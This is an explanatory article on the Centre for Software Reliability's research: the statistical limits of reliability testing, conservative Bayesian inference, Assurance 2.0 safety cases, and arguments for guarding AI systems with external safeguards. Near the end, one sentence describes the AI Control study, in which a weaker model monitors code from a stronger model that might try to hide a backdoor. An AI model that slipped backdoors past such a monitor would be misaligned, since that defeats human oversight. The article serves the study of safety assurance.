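# The Centre for Software Reliability and safety cases for frontier AI

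## The Centre and the limits of testing

The Centre for Software Reliability (CSR) is a research centre at City St George's, University of London. It studies how far people can trust systems that depend on software, and what evidence would justify that trust. Its researchers have worked on nuclear reactor protection systems, medical infusion pumps and air traffic control. City University, as it was then called, set up the Centre in 1983 with the statistician Bev Littlewood as its first director, and Newcastle University had a sister centre of the same name. Reliability theory at the time came from hardware, where parts wear out, whereas software fails because of design mistakes that have no effect until a particular input triggers them.

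Lorenzo Strigini joined from a research institute in Pisa and later became director. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield share a chair in systems and software dependability. Both also belong to Adelard, a safety consultancy that is now part of NCC Group. Bloomfield was a founding partner, and Bishop's profile at City St George's, University of London lists him as Chief Scientist. A paper by the two may therefore come from CSR, Adelard or both.

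The European project Predictably Dependable Computing Systems (PDCS) helped fund the 1993 paper on the limits of testing. CSR also took part in Design for Validation (DeVa), a European project that Randell directed from Newcastle, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Brian Randell* page. From 2000 to 2006 the interdisciplinary project DIRC brought social scientists into the study of dependability. The Centre also studies the risk and resilience of critical infrastructure services that rely on one another. In October 2019 Bloomfield, Strigini and their colleague Peter Popov joined Intel's research institute on safe automated vehicles, with US$278,000 for City's team, according to the Centre's *News* page.

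It is not clear who leads CSR today. The Centre's undated *Staff* page, which looks old, lists Strigini as director. The *Contact CSR* page lists no director and gives Ilir Gashi, a professor of computer science, as the contact for research enquiries. The Centre is still active, although its latest news item dates from 2021. Its researchers published new results in November 2025 and August 2026. In April, City St George's, University of London advertised a post, *Senior Research Fellow* (2026), to consolidate the Centre's Assurance 2.0 method, which the Centre had developed partly under programmes for Intel and the UK's AI Security Institute.

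### How rarely, and how sure

Dependability covers a system's safety, security, reliability and related properties. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any critical property. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a common notation for both, comes from Adelard.

Many safety cases need a number for how often the system fails. Some systems, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, act only when something goes wrong elsewhere. For these the usual number is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act. Flight control software works continuously, so engineers use a failure rate per hour instead.

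Confidence is the probability that a claim about the system is true. In the statement "we have 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000", the 1 in 1,000 describes the system, while the 99% describes how well the evidence supports the claim. A system may be very reliable even though nobody has grounds for believing so, and more testing will then raise confidence without making the system any more reliable.

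If a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of it passing n independent demands in a row would be 0.999^n, which drops below 1% at n = 4,603. About 4,600 failure-free demands therefore support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The same run supports a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with only 37% confidence, and raising that to 99% takes about 46,000 failure-free demands.

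This is confidence in the classical sense, a statement about the test, meaning that a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse would rarely pass it. The Bayesian approach, which CSR's researchers prefer, gives a probability about the system itself but requires a prior, a belief held before the test. If every value of the pfd is considered equally likely beforehand, the number of test demands required under the two approaches differs by only one.

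A system in continuous use with failure rate λ has probability e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failure. To be 99% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough for λt to reach about 4.6. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a familiar target in civil aviation, that means 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 525 years each. If one failure occurred during testing, the total would rise to about 6.6 billion hours, even if the software were left unchanged afterwards.

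These calculations assume, above all, that test inputs occur with the same frequencies as in real use, a pattern known as the operational profile. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, called this one of the main problems of reliability testing and worked out how to adjust a result when a new pattern of use exercises different parts of the program. The calculations also assume that demands are independent and that the software does not change, so the count of tests restarts after a patch unless somebody can show that the patch did no harm. The testers must also recognise every failure. If they check results against a wrong specification, no amount of testing will reveal the error.

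### The argument of 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to requirements already in force. Civil aircraft had to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and a processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion. They called such levels ultra-high but did not think them unreasonable, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, the aviation figure still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But the official figure excluded software faults, and the certification guidance of the time set no number for them because no available method could support one.

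Their central calculation assumes an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours.

Nobody starts from ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this prior was rather unrealistic. So they asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their most favourable worked example, the observer must already put that chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

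They also considered whether other kinds of evidence could justify the strong prior belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n past projects, then under the same sort of ignorance the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Separately developed versions of a program tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but they judged that it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Even a team that had built an ultra-reliable system would not know it until after a great deal of operational use. They favoured designing the software's surroundings so that it does not need ultra-high dependability, as the UK nuclear industry did when its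 guidelines gave safety-critical software no credit for a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000.

### When software fails and programmers fix it

Running without failure is the best case, but most software fails during testing, and programmers repair it as they go. Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures to estimate the program's current reliability and forecast the time until the next failure.

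The forecasts show diminishing returns from further testing. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini put the mean time to failure at 289 time units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing gave less than four times the reliability. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early on. The remaining faults are hard to find, and removing one barely improves reliability. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

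There are dozens of such models, and they disagree. Choosing the one with the most plausible assumptions has not worked well, so Littlewood and his colleagues judged models by how well they had predicted failures of the product being assessed. Each model forecasts the interval before the next failure, and the assessor compares the forecast with the interval that occurs. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure with eight models to 528 disengagements, occasions when control passed from a Waymo self-driving car to its human driver, over 51 months. For each forecast, they recorded the probability that the model had given to an interval no longer than the one that occurred. In a well-calibrated model, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the eight models were systematically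 too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its own past errors removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together, at a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

That is useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues point out a gap in it as evidence of safety. The forecast that matters is the one after the latest change, and if that change made things much worse, the model's forecast won't reflect it until the next failure.

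Bishop and Bloomfield took a more pessimistic route and looked for a ceiling that holds whatever the individual faults are like. They first published the result as Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, with Adelard as their only listed affiliation. The full derivation in Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, under both affiliations, is short:

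1. A fault that causes failures at rate λ escapes notice for t hours of use with probability e^(−λt).
2. It can do harm later only if it escaped, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is λe^(−λt).
3. This expression is largest when λ = 1/t. Faults with higher rates have probably been caught by then, and faults with lower rates hardly matter. At the maximum it equals 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718.
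4. With N faults, the expected failure rate of the whole program is therefore at most N/(e·t).

N is the number of faults at the start of the period of use, before any repairs. Ten initial faults and 10,000 hours of use give a ceiling of about 3.7 failures per 10,000 hours. The ceiling applies to an average over many possible programs, so a particular program can exceed it. For example, a single fault at the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it does, the true failure rate is 1/t, well above the ceiling.

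The derivation assumes a stable pattern of use, faults that do not interact, and an immediate and correct repair after each failure. If every fault must cause d failures before somebody fixes it, the bound grows by a factor of d. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) presents evidence that failure rates in real programs follow a log-normal distribution, which would lower the bound by a factor of two or three for complex software. These adjustments do not make the billion-hour target practical to demonstrate. Even a program with a single initial fault needs about 370 million hours of use before the original bound falls to one failure per billion hours.

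Yet fatal airliner accidents are rare. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) calculated how many there could be if testing can show only that each critical system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, the world could expect 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual figure was around 40, from all causes.

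Bishop's explanation is that other safeguards catch most failures and that engineers fix faults once they have seen them. If one failure in ten leads to a successful fix, a fault causes ten failures on average over the whole fleet's lifetime. If one dangerous failure in a thousand ends in an accident, the expected total is 0.01 accidents. With a three-month delay before each fix, the accident rate over five years of sales averages 1.3 per billion hours, close to the aviation target. These inputs are estimates, and the calculation assumes only one dangerous fault. Regulators would also have to accept a low average risk even though the first passengers may face a higher one, and Bishop acknowledged that no certification body accepted this type of reasoning.

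### What changed in twenty years

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini, by then both at CSR, returned to their earlier argument and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million, while the proposed UK EPR reactor needed 1 in a billion.

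Cheap computing made very long simulated tests feasible, which eases the problem of running enough tests. But after a billion simulated demands, the assessor's main worry becomes whether the simulator accurately reproduces real conditions and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

They also pointed out that their paper set no fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Other writers, including sympathetic ones, had often read it that way, usually putting the limit at a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. An assessor supports a claim at a given level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence depend on the system and on how much evidence somebody will pay for.

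Littlewood and Strigini would mainly have changed the emphasis on confidence in their 1993 argument. Some engineers they respected thought that assigning probabilities to design faults encouraged self-delusion. Others had used the argument to defend the existing aviation rules, saying that certifiers are right not to ask for proof of a one-in-a-billion failure probability if nobody can provide it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the doubt exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They saw it as an advantage if an honest calculation showed, before a system entered service, that there was little reason for confidence in it.

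### Conservative Bayesian inference

Quantifying confidence in a system's reliability requires a prior. Ordinary Bayesian practice uses a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. No engineer knows that much, so analysts tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. The choice has little effect when the data include many failures, but it is risky when they include none, because the conclusion may then rest largely on the shape of a curve that nobody can defend.

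In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and Littlewood, with their CSR colleagues Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright, proposed what became conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test, and the assessor reports that answer.

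Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in their 2019 paper. Two of the five authors, Salako and Strigini, were from CSR, and the other three, including Zhao, worked at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The paper's benchmark was a well-known RAND Corporation study, which had used classical statistics to calculate that a self-driving car needs to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

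Suppose the maker aims at a car 100 times safer than that, and has grounds before any road test to be 90% sure of having succeeded. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability on the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the other 10% on a rate barely above the human one, where a car that fails the claim is hardest to tell from one that passes. The maker starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. Each fatality-free mile raises the odds by a tiny, known factor, so reaching 19 to 1 takes 69 million miles. A maker who is only 10% sure at the start needs 476 million, far more than RAND's figure.

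The figures of 69 million and 275 million miles use different notions of confidence, and the reduction comes entirely from the prior. By the same formula, a maker who began 95% sure would need no miles at all. Littlewood and Strigini described this circularity in 1993. Zhao and colleagues suggest escaping it with a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They say that how to support strong enough priors remains unsolved. In the journal version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) again say that prior knowledge helps a lot if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

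After 43 fatalities, the method also requires 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under the classical approach. With only the one prior belief, no number of miles can support a claim of greater safety than the original engineering goal.

All the mileage figures depend on the assumption that each mile carries the same chance of a fatality, independent of other miles. Developers retrain their cars constantly, so this is at best an approximation. Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption for cars whose safety depends mainly on a subsystem that stays the same while the learning parts change.

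*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to neural networks. It equated the pfd with the network's generalisation error, the probability that the network misclassifies an input drawn from real use, and took the partial prior from evidence about how developers built, trained and verified the network. None of the paper's authors gave CSR as their affiliation.

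Later work at the Centre has mostly added caution about the method's assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gave a general solution for one common family of problems. They stressed that conservatism is relative, because the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another, and a result that is conservative under one statistical model may be too optimistic under another. They cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence between demands significantly affected the conclusions.

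Safety claims also depend on how much detail the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad show that assuming the worst about the missing detail can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

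## How Assurance 2.0 builds and challenges a safety case

Testing alone rarely gives enough confidence in a critical system, so a safety case combines test results with other evidence, and its writers must explain why the combination is sufficient. Notations for setting out that explanation step by step, including Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), appeared in the 1990s. A CAE diagram is a tree in which the top claim, for example that a system is safe enough to operate, divides into subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test reports. Each step includes an argument for why the claim follows from the subclaims or evidence below it.

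Adelard's interest in such arguments came from nuclear power. Bloomfield had worked for Britain's state electricity company on assessing the software proposed for reactor protection at what became Sizewell B. He and his colleague Peter Froome then founded Adelard to apply these ideas.

### Two legs

Sizewell B has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. The software was originally meant to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 10,000. But Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the system on that basis, and extensive testing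 later supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

The experience shaped the UK's 2006 safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities, under which a justification has two legs. In the first, the supplier shows that it produced the software well. In the second, independent assessors check the finished software, the production process and the test programme. Any weakness they find in production requires measures that compensate for that particular weakness.

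A British defence standard had already recommended two-legged arguments but did not specify how much confidence the second leg adds. Littlewood and his CSR colleague David Wright studied this in 2007 using a probabilistic model of an idealised safety system, with statistical testing and formal verification as the two legs. In one plausible case, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, adding entirely favourable evidence from the second leg reduced confidence below what the first leg gave alone. They took no position on how often this happens with real experts and systems.

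Bloomfield and his colleagues also argued in 2013 that "if it's not secure, it's not safe", and called their approach security-informed safety. An attacker can deliberately cause failures that a safety case treats as rare accidents, so the people writing the case need to reconsider each claim with attacks in mind.

### From a broad claim to a test report

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, kept the CAE tree but tightened the rules for building it. They objected that subclaims often suggested the claim above them without establishing it, that authors had too many ways to argue, and that people building a case for their own system tend to notice mainly what supports it. Their method allows only five kinds of argument step, called blocks, and makes searching for objections part of building the case.

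Take an imaginary shuttle that an AI system drives around a campus at up to 20 km/h. A guard, a separate and simpler component, scans the road with a laser and brakes if somebody is in the way. The top claim is that the guard keeps the shuttle from hitting people. From there, the argument could run down to the evidence as follows:

1. **Concretion** makes a broad claim precise. At up to 20 km/h on the campus route, the guard stops the shuttle before it reaches anybody in its path.
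2. **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts. The guard detects anybody in the path at least 10 metres ahead, and the shuttle stops less than 10 metres after detection.
3. **Calculation** works out a quantity in one claim from quantities in others. If the guard reacts within 0.3 seconds and the brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s², it stops in about 4.8 metres.
4. **Substitution** derives a claim from a similar claim about a different property or a different description of the system. The brakes achieve 5 m/s² on the campus route because they achieved it in 200 tests on a track.
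5. **Evidence incorporation** connects the test report to the claim that the 200 tests took place and had these results.

The team measured braking on the track, while the useful claim concerns braking on the route. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows why the difference matters with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11) of planes returning from combat. The count covered only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes, even though the count had seemed a reason to armour the fuselage.

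Most steps also need a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. The side-claim for the decomposition above is that nobody can enter the shuttle's path less than 10 metres ahead. Without it, both subclaims could be true and the shuttle could still hit somebody who steps out from behind a parked van. The subclaims and side-claim together entail the parent claim, meaning that it must be true if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to meet this standard.

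Explaining why track tests are a good guide to braking on the route could take many pages on tyres, road surfaces and loads. Bloomfield and Rushby would put that explanation in a separate theory, which specialists would write and review once so that many safety cases could reuse it. Anyone who uses the theory in a safety case still has to show that it applies to their system.

The premises of a real argument rarely entail its conclusion without a side-claim that is hard to establish, such as "we have identified every hazard". The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticise this style of reasoning, which she thought misrepresented informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the label "with pride". They reply that when a step only suggests its conclusion, the reason for doubt goes unstated, and that adding a side-claim lets reviewers examine it.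 Their rule, which allows exceptions, is to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Stating the side-claim makes a case easier to review, but it does not make the list of hazards more likely to be complete.

### Raising and answering doubts

A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of a safety case. Suppose a reviewer notices that the shuttle team tested the brakes only on a dry track, and attaches the defeater "the brakes are weaker in the rain" to the substitution step. Until the team resolves it, the claim about braking on the route counts as unsupported, and so do all the claims that depend on it.

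The team repeats the tests on a wet track, where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². The reviewer was right, so the team corrects the claim and redoes the calculation. The shuttle now needs about 6.8 metres to stop, which is still less than 10, so the top claim holds. The team keeps a record of the defeater and the answer, because later reviewers may well have the same doubt.

If the doubt had been unfounded, the team would have refuted it with a supporting argument. It can also accept a doubt as a remaining risk if its likelihood and worst consequences are together small enough. But small risks can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a tool that checks program code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

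The manifesto also proposes counter-cases, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough to make a counter-case. Bloomfield and Rushby said in 2020 that the usefulness of counter-cases still needed evaluation. They later added a sixth block, the exact defeater, which negates a claim so that a team can establish the claim by refuting the defeater.

The search for doubts can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard may be impossible to reach, since nobody can examine an objection that nobody has thought of. The manifesto says that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts its authors do not know about, which, taken literally, would rule out almost any real system.

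In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for a search thorough enough to make people confident that no decisive doubt remains. They compare it to hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the method's record and the care taken rather than by the number of hazards found. Counting resolved defeaters is one alternative, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the count does not define how much confidence each one adds. A team could also inflate the count with trivial doubts. Indefeasibility therefore remains a human judgement about how good the search was, and competent reviewers could disagree.

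### How confidence is judged

Good evidence is much more likely to appear if a claim is true than if it is false. Confirmation measures express this difference as a number. One of them, from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the logarithm of

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but faulty software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the method for checking test results is unreliable. After a pass, confidence that the software is correct is 99.5%, which implies that it was already 98.5% before the tests, since a pass only triples the odds.

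The same reasoning favours varied evidence. If software has already passed many tests, another pass is expected, so it adds less than a good result from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not require numbers here and often accept ratings such as low, medium and high.

Combining confidence across a whole argument is harder. The cautious rule is the "sum of doubts", under which the doubt about a claim is at most the total of the doubts about everything that supports it. Twenty steps at 99% confidence each therefore guarantee only 80% confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the confidences, which assumes the steps are independent, gives about 82%.

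Large arguments get low confidence under both rules. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) considered an argument with four layers of steps, each step having three subclaims and a side-claim. If confidence in each bottom claim is 99%, multiplication leaves 7% confidence in the top claim, and summing the doubts leaves none. Removing a branch and its evidence even raises the calculated confidence, unless somebody reassesses what remains.

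#### From confidence to a failure probability

A plant's safety case may need a failure probability that engineers can use in further calculations. In the 2011 work that led to conservative Bayesian inference, Bishop and colleagues derived such a figure for an expert whose only stated belief is that the pfd is below y, with doubt x. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

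y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

An expert who believes the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 99.91% confidence in that belief to claim 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues considered this too conservative to be useful on its own, but a short run without failures allows a much stronger claim. Someone with 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only about 1 in 95, but can claim about 1 in 1,750 after 50 failure-free demands. As with the self-driving cars, the claim can't be stronger than the original belief, here 1 in 2,000, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

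#### The 2025 method

By August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending multiplication and the sum of doubts for general use. In the new method, set out in their December report, assessors first decide how the subclaims support the parent claim and then choose a formula to match. The table applies several formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
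|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain of conditional probabilities (90%, then 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| They cover separate, equally important parts | Average | 85% |
| They address overlapping concerns, one set inside another | Highest of the three | 90% |
| They are independent kinds of support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

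The result ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so the assessor's view of how the subclaims relate matters more than small differences in confidence in each one. That view also affects how much a second leg adds. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90%, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent and sufficient, overall confidence falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

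Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA had earlier examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They altered the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from all 12. In one example, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In others, many strong subclaims hid a very weak one.

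Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound, and that nobody would accept an argument with such a weak part. Their new formula also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so confidence in safety in the hazard example would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. This fixes that example, but averaging can still hide one weak subclaim among many strong ones, and only the earlier human judgement prevents this.

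Graydon and Holloway also showed that averages depend on how an author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten parts would leave less confidence in each part.

Before the 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby had warned that the absolute numbers mean little and are mainly useful for comparing arguments and finding weak spots. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which used the method, repeats that warning. This is a limitation because a calculation that turns confidence into a forecast of failure-free operation must start with at least 90% confidence that the system has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that it might be hard to reach such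 a figure with their older rules, and expected people to make the final decision by weighing the case as a whole.

Other researchers are still trying different approaches. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of calculation fits Assurance 2.0 poorly because it mixes an argument's soundness with its strength.

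### Clarissa

Clarissa is a software tool for building and checking Assurance 2.0 cases. It came out of ARCOS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to speed up software certification. Honeywell led the work with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas, and the team built the tool on Adelard's safety case editor, ASCE.

Clarissa checks that the argument is complete, shows which claims are affected by unresolved defeaters, and calculates confidence. It can also assemble parts of a case from templates that come with reusable theories. With the help of a language model, it can translate claims into a logical form and check them for inconsistencies and gaps.

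People still have to judge whether each step is sound. Clarissa treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so an unexamined step can look the same as one that reviewers have approved. Bloomfield and Rushby still called the tool a prototype in the May 2024 revision of their report, but their *Assurance 2.0* project page now lists it as available from Adelard. In their 2024 paper, they pointed to one small but realistic example of its use and said that others were in development.

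Neither the tool nor the method can supply reasons for confidence that are missing from the system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby warned that finding such reasons afterwards may be impossible for systems based on machine learning, because these systems lack the kind of structure and design that could provide them.

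## The argument for guarding AI instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look for confidence in the parts of the system that surround the AI. This approach grew out of earlier work at Adelard. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) used Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) to look for gaps in the assurance of autonomous and learning systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offered reusable arguments, including one for a system in which a safety monitor watches a machine learning component. The UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, funded the templates.

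Bloomfield and Rushby then set out the position in full in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which SRI published in 2024 and revised in June 2025. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the AI itself reliable, for example through careful training. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own dependability perspective, engineers rely on guards and other safeguards around the AI. Most real systems would mix the two, and safety cases differ in how much they rely on the AI's own good behaviour.

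### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. **Critical systems must fail far less often than everyday ones.** Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in 1,000, while fatal accidents in aircraft and cars call for about one in a billion. For risks to human existence they suggest one in a trillion, though they call all these figures speculative.
2. **Testing alone cannot show such low rates.** As Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, an assessor must already have strong reasons for confidence before testing starts.
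3. **With AI, nobody can supply those reasons.** They normally come from understanding the design, but training sets millions or billions of numerical weights whose combined effect nobody can fully explain.
4. **Safeguards outside the AI can limit the harm.** A guard can block a dangerous action, a separately developed system may succeed where the first one fails, and good planning can make some failures recoverable.
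5. **A safety case should therefore take little credit for the AI itself.**

The conclusion requires only that nobody can show how reliable AI is, so it can hold even if AI is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to resemble the second system, so fixing faults as they appear would do little to prevent further failures.

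Some guards need little information. A reactor's protection system relies on a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow. A conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area without assessing any of the AI's other decisions.

Self-driving cars are harder to guard because the guard must detect what is on the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would probably have failed to recognise the danger too. A guard with its own simple sensor could brake for any obstacle, but it would also brake hard for harmless objects such as a cardboard box.

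Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to add a layer like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, which acts before conditions become bad enough for an emergency shutdown. In a car, a second AI system could steer around doubtful objects early, so that the simple emergency brake rarely has to act. The safety case then requires only modest confidence in the second AI system, because the claim that the car is safe depends on the brake.

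### What AI safety frameworks leave out

In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute held a conference on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks. For the conference, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), which compared these frameworks with how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot.

They set out eight steps. Engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system must do there, analyse the hazards and set safety requirements. The engineers then check that those requirements deal with every hazard and specify how the system will work. Finally, they build it, verify it against the specification and present the whole justification in an assurance case.

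According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a mistake in verification. The accidents they attribute to engineering come from safety requirements that failed to deal with a hazard. Their example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the crashes killed 346 people. The engineers had not dealt adequately with the likelihood and consequences of such a fault, and checking the program against its specification would not have fixed this.

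Bloomfield and Rushby accuse AI companies and governments of a similar mistake: their frameworks treat the model as the system and pay too little attention to the people who use it, the organisations that depend on it and the infrastructure that delivers its updates. The frameworks concentrate on malicious users of very advanced future models without explaining how those hazards were chosen, and neglect ordinary errors that could become intolerable when millions of people use the same model. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diversity or layered defences. Developers instead adjusted the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Even Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove limits on an AI system's behaviour, explicitly covers only three of the eight steps.

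The criticism of hazard analysis is hard to act on. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it, and so can hardly carry out the first five steps. They suggest working through representative applications instead. By then, AI safety researchers had also begun to study outside checks. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to monitor code from the stronger GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4 might be trying to hide a backdoor in it.

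### Advice for the nuclear regulator

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to nuclear sites. Adelard wrote it for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the public version withholds the authors' names. Together with Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), it makes up the research report ONR-RRR-133.

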